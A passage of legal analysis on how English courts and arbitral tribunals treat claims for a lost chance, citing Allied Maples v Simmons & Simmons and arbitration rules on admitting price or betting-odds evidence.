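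English law also separates chances from past facts more explicitly than most American decisions do. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company said its solicitors' bad advice had cost it the chance to negotiate better terms. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to prove on the balance of probabilities what it would have done itself, while the court would value the chance that the other side would have agreed. The importer would likewise have to prove that it would have held out for more money, and the judge would then value the chance of getting it. Juries almost never sit in such cases. The main obstacle would be getting permission to call an expert, which a court gives only where the evidence is reasonably required.

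The dispute might never reach court, since a broker's standard terms often require arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules, arbitrators need not follow the legal rules of evidence, and England's Arbitration Act 1996 leaves the choice to the tribunal unless the parties agree otherwise. Arbitrators in the United States also have a reason to admit the price, because a court can set aside an award if they refused to hear material evidence. An importer's lawyer should therefore spend little time arguing that the price is admissible and much more showing that it is reliable. The Skënderbeu panels, which accepted the odds and then looked for support outside the betting, are a good guide to what arbitrators will want, such as recent sales of similar claims or a memo in which the broker's own analyst put the chance at 60%.
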